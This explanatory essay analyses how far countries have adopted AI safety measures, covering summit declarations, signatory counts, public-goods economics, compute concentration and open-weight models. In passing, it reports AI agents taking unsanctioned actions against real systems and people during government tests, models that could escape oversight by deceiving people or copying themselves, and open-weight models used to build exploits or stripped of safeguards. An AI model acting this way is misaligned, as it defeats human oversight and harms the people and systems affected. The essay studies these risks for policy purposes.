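# International adoption of AI safety measures and the countries outside the AI policy community

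## What adopting an AI safety measure means, and which countries are left out

An AI safety measure is a concrete practice or rule meant to reduce serious harm from artificial intelligence, such as testing a model before release or telling the authorities when a model fails badly. Since 2023, governments have discussed such measures at a series of international summits, at the United Nations and in smaller groups of states. Most of what they have agreed is voluntary. The statement signed by 86 countries at the New Delhi summit in February 2026 contained no concrete commitments to regulate AI, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure trustworthy robust AI* (2026).

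A binding agreement among a few governments would have a different weakness. If twenty countries agreed that no company may release a powerful AI model until an independent body has tested it, the other 170-odd countries would not be bound. A developer there could release an untested model, a data center could host it, and a criminal could rent it to attack a bank in one of the twenty. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025), a study for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, calls this the "barrel effect", because a barrel holds water only up to its shortest stave, and a gap in one country's rules can grow into a risk for everyone. The comparison fits some measures better than others, because very few countries build such models.

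### Frontier models, safety measures and safety institutes

The models in question are frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can draft a contract, write software and answer questions about viruses, so looking at one use isn't enough to judge its dangers. A few companies build these models, mostly in the United States and China. Because the frontier keeps moving, lawmakers who want a fixed threshold need something they can measure. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law, covers models that took more than 10²⁶ computational operations to train. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) used that threshold to sort countries in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. They estimated that even France and Canada, home to the AI companies Mistral AI and Cohere, had no frontier developer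 in July 2026.

There are four main AI safety measures. Pre-deployment testing means checking a model for dangerous capabilities and failures before its release, for example whether it gives real help toward a biological weapon. Incident reporting means telling the authorities, or other states, about serious failures and misuse. Weight security means protecting a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because anyone who steals a copy can run the model outside its developer's control. Limits on dangerous development are rules that stop or suspend work on systems too risky to build or release. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh want an international mechanism that could do this quickly.

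AI safety institutes, whatever their official names, are government-backed bodies that test advanced models and research their risks. Britain and the United States launched theirs in the same week of November 2023. In May 2024, ten states and the European Union commended the work to create such bodies in a joint statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2024). By February 2025, nine countries and the EU had one, according to the *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025), which ranks 40 countries. Yi Zeng, who co-led the World Internet Conference study, wrote the index's introduction.

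A body's name is a poor guide to whether it works on AI safety. The US institute has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). One of the nine bodies in the *Global Index for AI Safety* is Argentina's Artificial Intelligence Unit for Security, which the Argentine government announced as a tool against cybercrime.

### From a signature to a working rule

A state adopts a safety measure by endorsing it, putting it into law, gaining the capacity to apply it, and then applying it. Endorsements are by far the easiest step to count, so people quote the number of signatures. Incident reporting is one example of a measure that requires much more work after a state signs.

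Endorsing a declaration expresses political support but, unlike signing and ratifying a treaty, creates no legal duty. In May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU endorsed the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). For incident reporting, the equivalent would be a promise to share information. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of a United Nations expert advisory body, proposes such an arrangement, in which governments would meet twice a year and, among other business, voluntarily tell one another about AI incidents that had stretched or overwhelmed their own agencies. A minister's endorsement of this proposal would not require companies in that country to report incidents.

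The same complaint has come up over military AI, where more than 60 countries endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" in September 2024. *The REAIM “Blueprint for Action” Needs Skin in the Game* (2025), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, argued that the text would not advance its cause unless the endorsers committed resources to it.

Law is the second step. A useful reporting law specifies who must report, what counts as an incident, and who receives the report. California and the EU both have such a law for advanced models, but the two differ. California requires reports of "critical safety incidents", a category with no direct counterpart in the EU's AI Act, so a company could have to report under one law and not the other. Schwab and colleagues, citing an earlier comparison, note that neither law requires reports of near misses or has a way to add up related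 incidents that are each too small to report alone.

Elsewhere, the law mostly does not bind the developer. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, none of which has a frontier developer, only 22 percent of the provisions relevant to general-purpose AI are in binding law. Reports there go through channels that legislators created for other purposes, and the duty to report falls on the platforms, purchasers and supervised firms that those older rules already covered. A bank may have to tell its regulator that an AI system failed, while the company that trained the underlying model may have no obligation to that country.

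Capacity is probably the hardest step. Someone has to receive each incident report, understand it and know what to do next, and the number of reports is growing. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. Four in five of the government bodies that Schwab and colleagues mapped have mandates that predate general-purpose AI. Almost none of the bodies that evaluate models have the power to act on what they find.

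The problem extends beyond small or poor states. China's counterpart to a safety institute, the China AI Safety and Development Association, has government backing, but it had no dedicated staff or budget and no Chinese-language website, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*.

Application, finally, means that a report arrives, an official acts on it and something changes. Britain's AI Security Institute illustrates part of what this requires. In July 2026 the institute and two frontier developers published accounts of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during tests. The institute had recorded nineteen such events across ten test runs, and it knew about them because its own staff were running the tests. A government with a good reporting law but no such staff would depend on the developer's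 word.

### Counting the countries outside

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh give two counts of the countries left out. Both measure endorsement or attendance rather than adoption, and people usually cite them as stronger evidence than they are.

The larger count comes from the UN advisory body. Its members took seven international AI initiatives and checked which of the 193 UN member states had joined each one. The seven were:

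- the 2019 AI principles of the OECD, a club of mostly rich economies
- the 2019 AI principles of the G20
- a 2022 ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI
- the drafting group for the Council of Europe's AI treaty, which worked from 2022 to 2024
- a 2023 statement by G7 ministers
- the declaration of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park
- the ministerial declaration of the 2024 AI summit in Seoul

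Seven states had joined all of them, and 118 had joined none.

The first of those figures is almost meaningless. The seven states are the members of the G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States), and one of the sampled texts is a G7 statement, so no other country could have been party to all of them. The 118 is the informative figure, and it is starker when broken down by region.

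| UN regional group | Member states | In none of the seven initiatives |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 |
| Africa | 54 | 48 |

Many of the remaining 75 states are barely inside: 44 of them had joined only one or two initiatives.

The advisory body deliberately excluded the 2021 recommendation on AI ethics from UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, and two 2024 General Assembly resolutions on AI. That is defensible, since a text that nearly every state has adopted cannot show which states are missing from smaller initiatives. Its exclusion of regional agreements is a bigger problem. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, which 49 of the African Union's 55 members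 endorsed after a summit in Rwanda in April 2025. Only six African states had been in any of the seven initiatives. By subtraction, at least 42 of the 48 absent African states must have endorsed the declaration, so they were taking part in AI diplomacy that the UN count did not cover.

In another respect, the count is too generous, because it credits countries for sitting in the Council of Europe's drafting group. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay all took part in that negotiation, but by July 2025 no country of the "Global Majority", Okolo and Raji's term for the economically marginalized countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania, had signed the resulting treaty. Being listed as a participant also does not prove that a country influenced the text. Okolo and Raji object to the practice of inviting such countries to sign agreements that others have already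 drafted. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, estimates that over 100 countries have no meaningful voice in AI governance.

The second count is smaller and much less reliable. According to Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, only six of the 40 countries in the *Global Index for AI Safety* had signed all five key international declarations and initiatives on AI safety: Britain, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Two of the five are declarations on military AI, one from 2023 and the other the 2024 Blueprint. A third counts attendance at the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024, not a signature. Only the remaining two, the Bletchley declaration and the Seoul ministerial statement, are texts about AI safety in the usual sense.

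The table behind the count also contains errors. It marks thirteen countries, including Australia, Norway, Denmark and Malaysia, as absent from the 2023 military declaration, but they appear on the list of endorsers from the Government of the Netherlands (2023), which hosted that summit. The table also marks Canada and Australia as absent from the 2024 Blueprint. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024) includes Canada among the 61 signatories, and the news item *International Guidelines for Military AI*, citing Reuters, includes Australia. With these corrections, eight countries have all five measures.

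Eight is also the maximum possible under this method, because only eight of the 40 countries attended the network's meeting. The sample includes only one African country, South Africa. It leaves out Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, which all endorsed the Seoul statement.

Both counts are out of date. The 86 signatories in New Delhi outnumber the 75 states that had any tie to the UN body's seven initiatives in 2024, so at least a few are newcomers. The *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), the third military declaration, lists 45 endorsers, including Ghana, Kenya and Senegal but not the United States or China. Adding it to the five texts drops the United States from the leading group.

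### Who the outsiders are

The AI policy community consists of the governments, institutes, companies and advocacy groups that regularly attend and shape international meetings on AI safety. The countries outside it are not all poor, non-Western or hostile to safety rules, although the regional figures can give that impression. Norway, one of the richest countries in the world, joined neither the Bletchley declaration nor the Seoul statement and was not at the first meeting of the institutes' network. Some non-Western countries are insiders. Singapore, for example, has all five items in the *Global Index for AI Safety* and designated its safety institute in May 2024, before Canada or South Korea had one.

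Hostility is harder to judge from a list of names. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh describe a difference in priorities: technologically advanced states worry about breakthroughs, competitive advantage and security risks, while developing countries want access to the technology, skills and local uses. But a government can want both computing power for its universities and tested models, and some at the edge of the policy community plainly do. Kenya and Nigeria host no frontier developer, yet each is drafting duties on AI providers that are among the most demanding Schwab and colleagues found in their sample. These are still drafts, and Okolo and Raji judged an earlier Nigerian bill to be short on legal and technical requirements, but both countries are moving toward more regulation.

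By contrast, the United States belongs to every initiative in both counts, but Chatham House, a London policy institute, judges that the US government currently prefers to shield the AI industry from any regulation.

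## Which safety measures need countries that build no frontier models

The case for bringing nearly every country into AI safety rests on four premises:

1. Harm from AI crosses borders.
2. Models, data centers and developers can move to countries with weaker rules.
3. Rules that a few states write lack legitimacy with everyone else.
4. Excluded states may join rival arrangements.

The obvious objection to involving countries that build no frontier models, such as Paraguay, is that the United States and China hold almost everything that needs controlling. It might be enough for those two governments to impose the same tests on their own companies. The United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025 and China 35, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its yearly AI index. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of research on chips and data centers,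 estimates that 72 percent of the AI computing power installed since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Dror Poleg, who charts Epoch's data, finds that the two countries account for nearly all of the computing power used to train the largest models.

In economics, a "privileged group" has the means and the motive to supply a public good (a benefit that reaches everyone and that one country's use doesn't diminish) whatever others do. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues) suggests that great powers might supply AI safety this way, by enforcing standards that mainly serve their own interests. It adds that their uncoordinated decisions could also feed a race.

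### Testing the four premises

A safety measure needs a country's cooperation only if the harm it prevents could start in that country. A faulty model trained in California could disable a hospital in Peru, yet the rule that would prevent this is California's. Peru has an interest in that rule and a fair claim to be heard on it, but isn't needed to make it work. Adan's *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, written just before the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, gives a good example of harm that could start in a country like Peru. Biological design tools, AI programs that could help someone build a biological weapon, need comparatively little computing power. If one country fails to stop the publication of a dangerous one, people everywhere can get it.

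The second premise covers model weights, data centers and whole developers, which move at very different speeds. Weights can be copied across a border in hours. Data centers take months to build; *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites a record of about four months for a frontier facility and twelve months for the fastest planned build at gigawatt scale. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Gulf states are already offering energy and capital to attract developers. A company may not even have to move, because anyone can use chips in Malaysia remotely, as Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI chips, pointed out on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*. Relocating a whole developer is harder, since its staff, investors and customers would mostly stay behind. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, nonetheless expects companies to look for permissive jurisdictions.

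On paper, countries outside the two leaders have about a hundred times the hardware needed for one training run at California's legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI's estimates leave them about 18 percent of the world's AI computing power. Stanford HAI puts the world total at the end of 2025 at 17.1 million H100-equivalents (the H100 is an Nvidia chip that serves as a common unit), so their share is very roughly three million. A run at the threshold would take about 30,000 H100s for 100 days if the chips ran at 40 percent of their rated speed. But the hardware is spread across many separate places, and some of it belongs to American companies that US law can reach. Five American companies own an estimated 71 percent of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI.

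The leading states could also try to keep advanced chips from everyone else, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of them. But Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The middle estimate equals about a third of China's total computing power. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Stopping that trade requires enforcement by Malaysian customs officers, regardless of US policy.

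The evidence for the legitimacy premise is weaker. Adan cites two failed treaties that major economies negotiated among themselves, the Multilateral Agreement on Investment and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, and suggests that being left out made other countries mistrustful. But rich countries were themselves responsible for much of the failure. France withdrew from the investment talks in 1998, and the European Parliament rejected the counterfeiting treaty in 2012. Adan also lists arguments for small groups, and the examples there are stronger: the EU's data protection law, which influenced rules around the world, and a global minimum tax on companies, which began in the OECD and the G20 and grew to include more than 130 countries.

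Legitimacy still matters for moral and practical reasons. People should have a say in rules that affect them deeply, whether or not excluding them makes treaties fail. A government that had no part in making a rule also has little reason to spend its officials' time enforcing it.

Adan warned in 2023 that China was courting developing countries and that the BRICS group had announced an AI study group. China has since started its World AI Cooperation Organization. Western governments have reason to worry that such rival arrangements could reduce their influence, but the effect on safety depends on what the organization requires of its members. If it required serious testing, a state that joined would be adopting a safety measure. China is also one of the two countries that any frontier agreement needs, so "rival" is a poor description of a body it leads.

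None of this settles whether "AI safety" needs wide adoption, because the answer differs from one measure to the next.

### Best effort, weakest effort and the sum of efforts

Economists used to assume that the amount of a public good is the sum of everyone's contributions. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) described two other possibilities. The amount may equal the smallest contribution, as a chain is only as strong as its weakest link, or the largest, as when many people seek a single prize and one success is enough for everyone.

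The economist Scott Barrett later applied these categories to states. Anomaly's (2009) review of his book gives the standard examples. One country could save everybody by building a system to deflect an asteroid. Eradicating polio requires every country to eliminate it, since the disease can spread again from any country that still has it. Slowing climate change depends on the world's total emissions, which Monaco's barely affect.

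Suppose three countries protect themselves at levels 9, 8 and 2. If the third country rises from 2 to 4, the weakest effort doubles, the sum goes from 19 to 21 and the best effort stays at 9. Helping that country is therefore vital if overall protection depends on the weakest effort, useful if it depends on the sum and pointless if it depends on the best effort.

Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, worked out what each participant would choose to do. Participant *i* makes an effort *x*ᵢ, which costs *c*ᵢ per unit, and receives a value *v*ᵢ if the system works. The probability *P* that it works rises with *F*, the combined effort, so each participant tries to maximize

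*P*(*F*)·*v*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ*x*ᵢ

where *F* is *x*₁ + *x*₂, the smaller of the two, or the larger. When *F* is the sum or the larger effort, the participant with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and the other rides free. When *F* is the smaller effort, nobody gains by exceeding it, and the participant with the lowest ratio sets the level for both.

Varian then let the group grow, with members who value success equally but face different costs. Under the sum rule, reliability improves because a larger group is more likely to include someone who can do the work cheaply. Under the weakest-link rule, it gets worse because the group is also more likely to include someone who finds the work very expensive. In this model, a safety measure that depends on all 193 governments would therefore be less reliable than one that depends on only a few.

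Hirshleifer showed that shortfalls are milder under the weakest-link rule and worse under the best-effort rule. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) confirmed this pattern in experiments. Members of a weakest-link group have a reason to contribute because they lose protection themselves if they shirk. The usual obstacle should therefore be the cost of the effort, and the usual remedy is to make it cheaper for the poorest members.

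That reasoning assumes the laggard wants the system to work. A government that earns money by hosting developers fleeing regulation elsewhere has a different motive, much like a tax haven, and free training for its officials won't change it. Barrett's *Why cooperate?* treats "mutual restraint", agreements on what states should not do, as a separate category, and limits on dangerous development belong in it.

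### Six measures and the countries they need

Blomquist and colleagues apply the three rules to AI. They put shared testing standards under sum of efforts and breakthroughs in safety research under best effort. They put basic monitoring, in every jurisdiction where people develop or deploy AI, under weakest link. Taken literally, that includes almost every country. This is too broad for most measures, because a country can be the weakest link only if the measure can fail there. The table below sorts six measures by where they can fail.

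| Measure | How efforts combine | Indispensable countries | What the others add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer testing | Weakest effort among states with frontier developers; best effort for inventing tests | United States, China | Tests in local languages and conditions |
| Weight security | Weakest effort among states where copies are stored | United States, China, any state hosting a copy | Little, unless they become hosts |
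| Data-center oversight | Sum of efforts, most of it from large hosts and chip suppliers | United States, China, Taiwan; Malaysia and the Gulf states as hosts or transit points | Customs checks, reports of new sites |
| Incident reporting | Sum of efforts | United States and China for failures at developers; no single state for failures in use | Most of the evidence about failures in use |
| Defense against misuse | Weakest effort for stopping attackers; each state's own effort for protecting itself | Every state | – |
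| Limit on dangerous development | Mutual restraint among states able to break the limit | United States and China at once, Taiwan for chips; later, any state that can gather enough chips | Time before someone else catches up |

The objection about concentration is largely right for developer testing. If the American and Chinese testing laws were good, identical laws in a hundred more countries would add little. Other countries' laws would matter more if those two countries had bad ones, because a country with a large market can refuse to admit an untested product.

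Weight security depends on nearly as few countries, though a single badly guarded copy abroad defeats the security at home. The United States tried to address this without asking other governments to legislate. An early 2025 rule required data center operators that wanted American chips to track and report where in the world they held those chips and closed model weights, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025). The next administration dropped the rule within months. Overseeing data centers more generally requires foreign cooperation because the hardware supply chain is global. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) gives that global supply chain as its first reason for preferring international agreements to domestic rules.

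Countries without developers have the most to offer in incident reporting. A model might give the same wrong dose to a clinic in Lima and another in Lagos, and neither mistake alone would reveal a pattern. Developers see some of these mistakes in their own records, but they may not learn what happened to the patients. Each additional country that reports incidents makes the evidence more complete. If one country doesn't take part, the others lose only some information, and its absence doesn't expose them to attack.

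Limiting dangerous development is the hardest case because it requires more countries as time passes. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without global enforcement, the next-closest country would probably catch up in a couple of years. Their draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of California's threshold, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. They expect a coalition led by the two powers to bring in nearly every other country by offering security and access to AI infrastructure and, if necessary, imposing sanctions. That is a guess about diplomacy, and they concede that the political will does not yet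 exist.

Finke assumes, less hopefully, that only the NATO members and China join such an agreement. The danger is then that a non-member acquires enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts to build. Non-members would therefore influence the treaty's terms even if they took no part in negotiating them. Because of this danger, Finke recommends that members be able to withdraw on only four months' notice, about as long as the fastest data center took to build.

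### What open-weight models change

Releasing an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, removes several of the controls in the table. A developer that hosts its own model can monitor how people use it, cut off abusers and repair safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes how the developer loses each of these powers over a downloaded copy, which its new owner can retrain, strip of its protections and pass on without the developer knowing. Securing the weights no longer serves a purpose, and incident reporting can no longer rely on the developer, who would otherwise be the best-informed source.

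Open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months on a general measure of capability since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. For cyberattack skills, Epoch AI found a gap of six to seven months in October. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the cyber gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. A country with weak defenses therefore has perhaps half a year between when a dangerous skill appears in a closed model and when anyone can download a model with comparable abilities.

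AI models' hacking skills are already useful to criminals. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. The US standards agency, NIST (2026), judged that another Chinese model, Kimi K3, could attack small and weakly defended company networks on its own once someone gave it initial access. In a test with no active defenders, Kimi K3 succeeded in one attempt out of ten, compared with six or seven for the best closed models.

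Open-weight models make defense against misuse a job for every state, since an attacker can work from any country. They also make testing before release more important, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards. The power to require that testing lies mainly with China, home of the leading open-weight developers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) suggests judging each release by its "marginal risk", the harm it adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already allow. By that standard, it matters most to catch the first open model with a dangerous skill, since the tenth would add very little risk.

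*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that closing open-weight models would, on its own, push the problem into less visible and less governable places, and that governments should concentrate on hardware. This is sensible for controlling how models are trained but less convincing for controlling how they are used. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match frontier models within a year or less, and governments are not going to inspect every home computer that can run one.

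Countries without frontier developers also have good reasons to want open weights. With them, they can adapt a model to a language that big companies neglect, run it on their own machines without sending data abroad, and depend less on a few foreign suppliers. Asking these countries to support a safety agreement that ended open releases would mean asking them to give up these benefits.

### What a state with no frontier developer gains and loses

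If the United States and China test frontier models properly, a low-income government with a handful of AI specialists gets safer models whether or not it has its own testing law. By Varian's logic, it should free-ride on their testing, and other countries would lose almost nothing if it did. Defense against misuse is different, because much of the benefit goes to the country that provides it.

*AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* (Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan, 2025) makes the broader claim that safety and security are conditions for lasting innovation, so developing countries should not treat them as a burden on it. The paper offers three kinds of evidence, which vary a lot in quality.

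A ransomware attack on Costa Rica in 2022 hit more than 20 government agencies and cost about 2.4 percent of a year's GDP. A loss that large makes a strong case for ordinary cybersecurity in small countries, and AI-assisted attacks can only strengthen that case. The paper also repeats an estimate that cybercrime cost African countries "10% of their gross domestic product", or $4.12 billion, in 2021. Those two numbers can't both be right, because Africa's economies produced more than $2.5 trillion that year, and $4.12 billion is less than 0.2 percent of that.

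The Kenyan mobile payment service M-PESA spread quickly in part because users believed their money was safe, and Wiaterek and colleagues expect trust to help AI spread in the same way. They add that stable rules attract foreign investors. The argument about trust is plausible, but Kenya's central bank let M-PESA start in 2007, years before the country had a law on mobile payments, so someone who wanted light regulation could cite the same case.

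Their last example is the Bataan nuclear plant in the Philippines, which cost over $2 billion and never operated. They blame this kind of failure on neglect of local conditions, such as limited engineering capacity and environmental hazards. The example is a good warning against buying technology that doesn't fit, but it offers little evidence about whether a health ministry should pay for AI evaluations. All three cases come from outside AI, so none shows an AI safety measure leading to more investment or wider use.

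The opposing argument is that skilled people and money are scarce. The engineer who could evaluate a chatbot is often the one who could build a crop-advice service, and the money for an AI safety institute could buy computing time for universities. This competition is already happening, as the number of countries with a national AI strategy keeps growing, especially among lower-income economies, according to Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026). Blomquist and colleagues think developing countries may reasonably see more economic benefit in deploying AI quickly than in taking on extra safety work. They also reject the answer that safe AI will eventually make everyone rich, because a government cannot ask its citizens to wait for that while others write the rules.

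This reply is a strong argument against copying rich countries' institutions. It is a much weaker argument against protecting a payments system or giving hospitals somewhere to report dangerous AI errors, because a country that deploys AI quickly will need both sooner. Nobody seems to have measured how far the reply applies, and the answer surely differs between Kenya and Chad.

Some burdens would fall on these countries even without a new institution. The early-2025 American rule capped the number of advanced chips that a large middle group of countries, from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia, could import, according to Rhodium Group. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would prohibit anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. An African university that wanted a modest cluster above that limit would have to accept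 inspectors because of a risk that American and Chinese companies created. Climate negotiators answered the same complaint with the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which all states have duties but those that did most to cause the problem have the heaviest.

A state's bargaining power over such terms depends on what it can withhold. Malaysia and the Gulf states can allow inspections of their data centers in exchange for chips or investment. A country without large data centers has far less to offer, even though a criminal could use a downloaded model in either kind of country.

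## The AI summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Britain, South Korea, France and India have hosted the four global AI summits since 2023. At the first, 28 countries agreed on a declaration about the dangers of frontier AI. Ninety countries have endorsed the fourth summit's declaration, which does not contain the word "safety". The signature lists record only endorsement, but they are good evidence of which governments the AI policy community has reached. The texts show what those governments were willing to support.

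### Who came and what they signed

Britain kept the Bletchley Park summit of 1–2 November 2023 small because the venue was small and the organizers wanted a tightly focused meeting, according to Matt Clifford, one of its planners, in UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). About 150 people eventually took part, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Most of the outside experts came from Britain and North America. The UK government's list of confirmed attendees, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), names 46 universities, research institutes and civil society bodies, including one from Africa (the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights) and one from Latin America (the National University of Córdoba).

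*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, lists 28 countries and the EU, including Brazil, China, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and resolved to study the risks together and develop policies suited to those risks. The declaration let each country choose its own approach and set no deadlines.

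On the second day, Britain continued the summit with a much smaller group. Ten countries, the EU and ten companies agreed to cooperate on testing new models before and after release. The chair's record of that session, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), refers to work with other governments "with aligned interests and relevant capabilities". China, India and every African and Latin American government were outside this group and had no part in deciding what the tests should cover. They could expect to see some test results for models that companies released in their countries, and the participants said they would look to help developing countries build testing skills.

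According to the chair's summary, some participants at Bletchley suggested that governments turn voluntary commitments into law, treat a model as dangerous until someone proves it safe, and start testing while a model is still in training. Participants agreed to return to these ideas at the summits in South Korea and France, but none became a commitment at either one.

The Seoul summit of 21–22 May 2024 was smaller than Bletchley and partly online. The co-hosts, South Korea and Britain, followed the Bletchley invitation list and again invited China only to the ministers' meeting, according to *The AI Seoul Summit* by CSIS, a Washington policy institute. The ten countries and the EU that had agreed on testing at Bletchley signed a leaders' declaration. Ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative signed a longer statement. Compared with the Bletchley Declaration, it gained Mexico and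 New Zealand as signatories and lost Brazil, China and Ireland. Chinese officials joined the ministers' talks in person, but the UK government's closing press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, doesn't explain why China didn't sign.

That ministerial statement contains the most specific safety language of any summit, and it is the only summit text that both describes intolerable capabilities and sets a date for acting on them. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources published it with the other Seoul texts in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Ministers recognized that a model could pose a severe risk if it could meaningfully help someone make or obtain chemical or biological weapons, or if it could escape human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself. They planned to identify thresholds,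 the levels at which such risks become severe unless developers reduce them, and hoped to have proposals ready before the French summit.

The date passed. More than 1,000 people, from over 100 countries, came to Paris on 10–11 February 2025, and the statement from that summit contains no thresholds. Its signatories commended the work at Bletchley and Seoul, and the one specific risk they promised to keep addressing was AI's effect on the integrity of information. The copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. Other counts go as high as 64, the figure in HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*. (The Paris declaration of November 2026, on controlling frontier models, is a different text.)

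The United States and Britain refused to sign the statement. The US government gave no immediate reason, Reuters reported, but Vice President JD Vance had used the summit to attack "hand-wringing about safety", according to *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025). A British spokesperson, by contrast, said the statement included too little on global governance, HCAMag reported.

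India's summit, on 16–20 February 2026, was the first in a developing country and the first that people could attend without an invitation. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) reports that it recorded 600,000 participants. The full declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), is mostly about access to AI, skills and economic growth. In its paragraphs on security, governments recognize the importance of secure systems and of voluntary measures led by industry, and they mention the Trusted AI Commons, a shared library of tools and benchmarks. The declaration does not contain the words "safety" or "risk".

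The United States and China both endorsed this text, for the first time since Bletchley. "We totally reject global governance of AI," Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, said in New Delhi, according to Devex's *The global south demands a voice on AI at India summit* (2026). His government could endorse the declaration without contradicting him because the text imposes no rules on anyone.

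| Summit | Attendance | Signatories of the widest text | African states | United States / China | What governments undertook on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | About 150 people | 28 countries, EU (New Zealand joined in 2024) | 3 | Yes / yes | Study frontier risks together; build policies to match |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Lower than Bletchley | 27 countries, EU | 3 | Yes / no | Identify thresholds for severe risk, with proposals before Paris |
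| Paris, February 2025 | Over 1,000 people | 58 countries, EU, African Union Commission | 7 | No / yes | Keep addressing risks to information integrity |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 600,000 recorded participants | 90 countries, EU, one UN agency | 12 | Yes / yes | Recognize the importance of security and voluntary industry measures |

### Why New Delhi has several signatory counts

Reports on the New Delhi summit give 86, 88, 91 or "more than 90" signatories, depending on the date of the count and whether it includes international organizations.

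On 21 February, India announced 88 endorsements. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister responsible, said these were 86 countries and two organizations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined over the next three days, bringing the total to 91. The foreign ministry's list now has 92 names: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. One more country must therefore have joined after 24 February. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) correctly uses "more than 90" for countries and organizations together, but that figure is slightly too high for countries alone.

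Which countries were new matters more than these numbers. In Paris, 34 countries signed that had not signed at Bletchley or Seoul, and 21 of them were EU members, so the rest of Europe accounted for most of what is often described as a big step toward wider participation. New Delhi also had 34 countries that were new to the series, but none was in the EU and nearly all were developing countries, from Bolivia and Paraguay to Ethiopia, Nepal and Fiji. This was the first real expansion beyond the AI policy community, though it still left 103 UN members outside, 42 of them African.

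### Five explanations for who signs

Common explanations for why summits mostly reach countries that already agree with the hosts are invitation lists, an agenda far from local priorities, the cost of sending experts, drafting by consensus, and competition from other forums. Four summits are too few to test these explanations properly, but they count against some of them.

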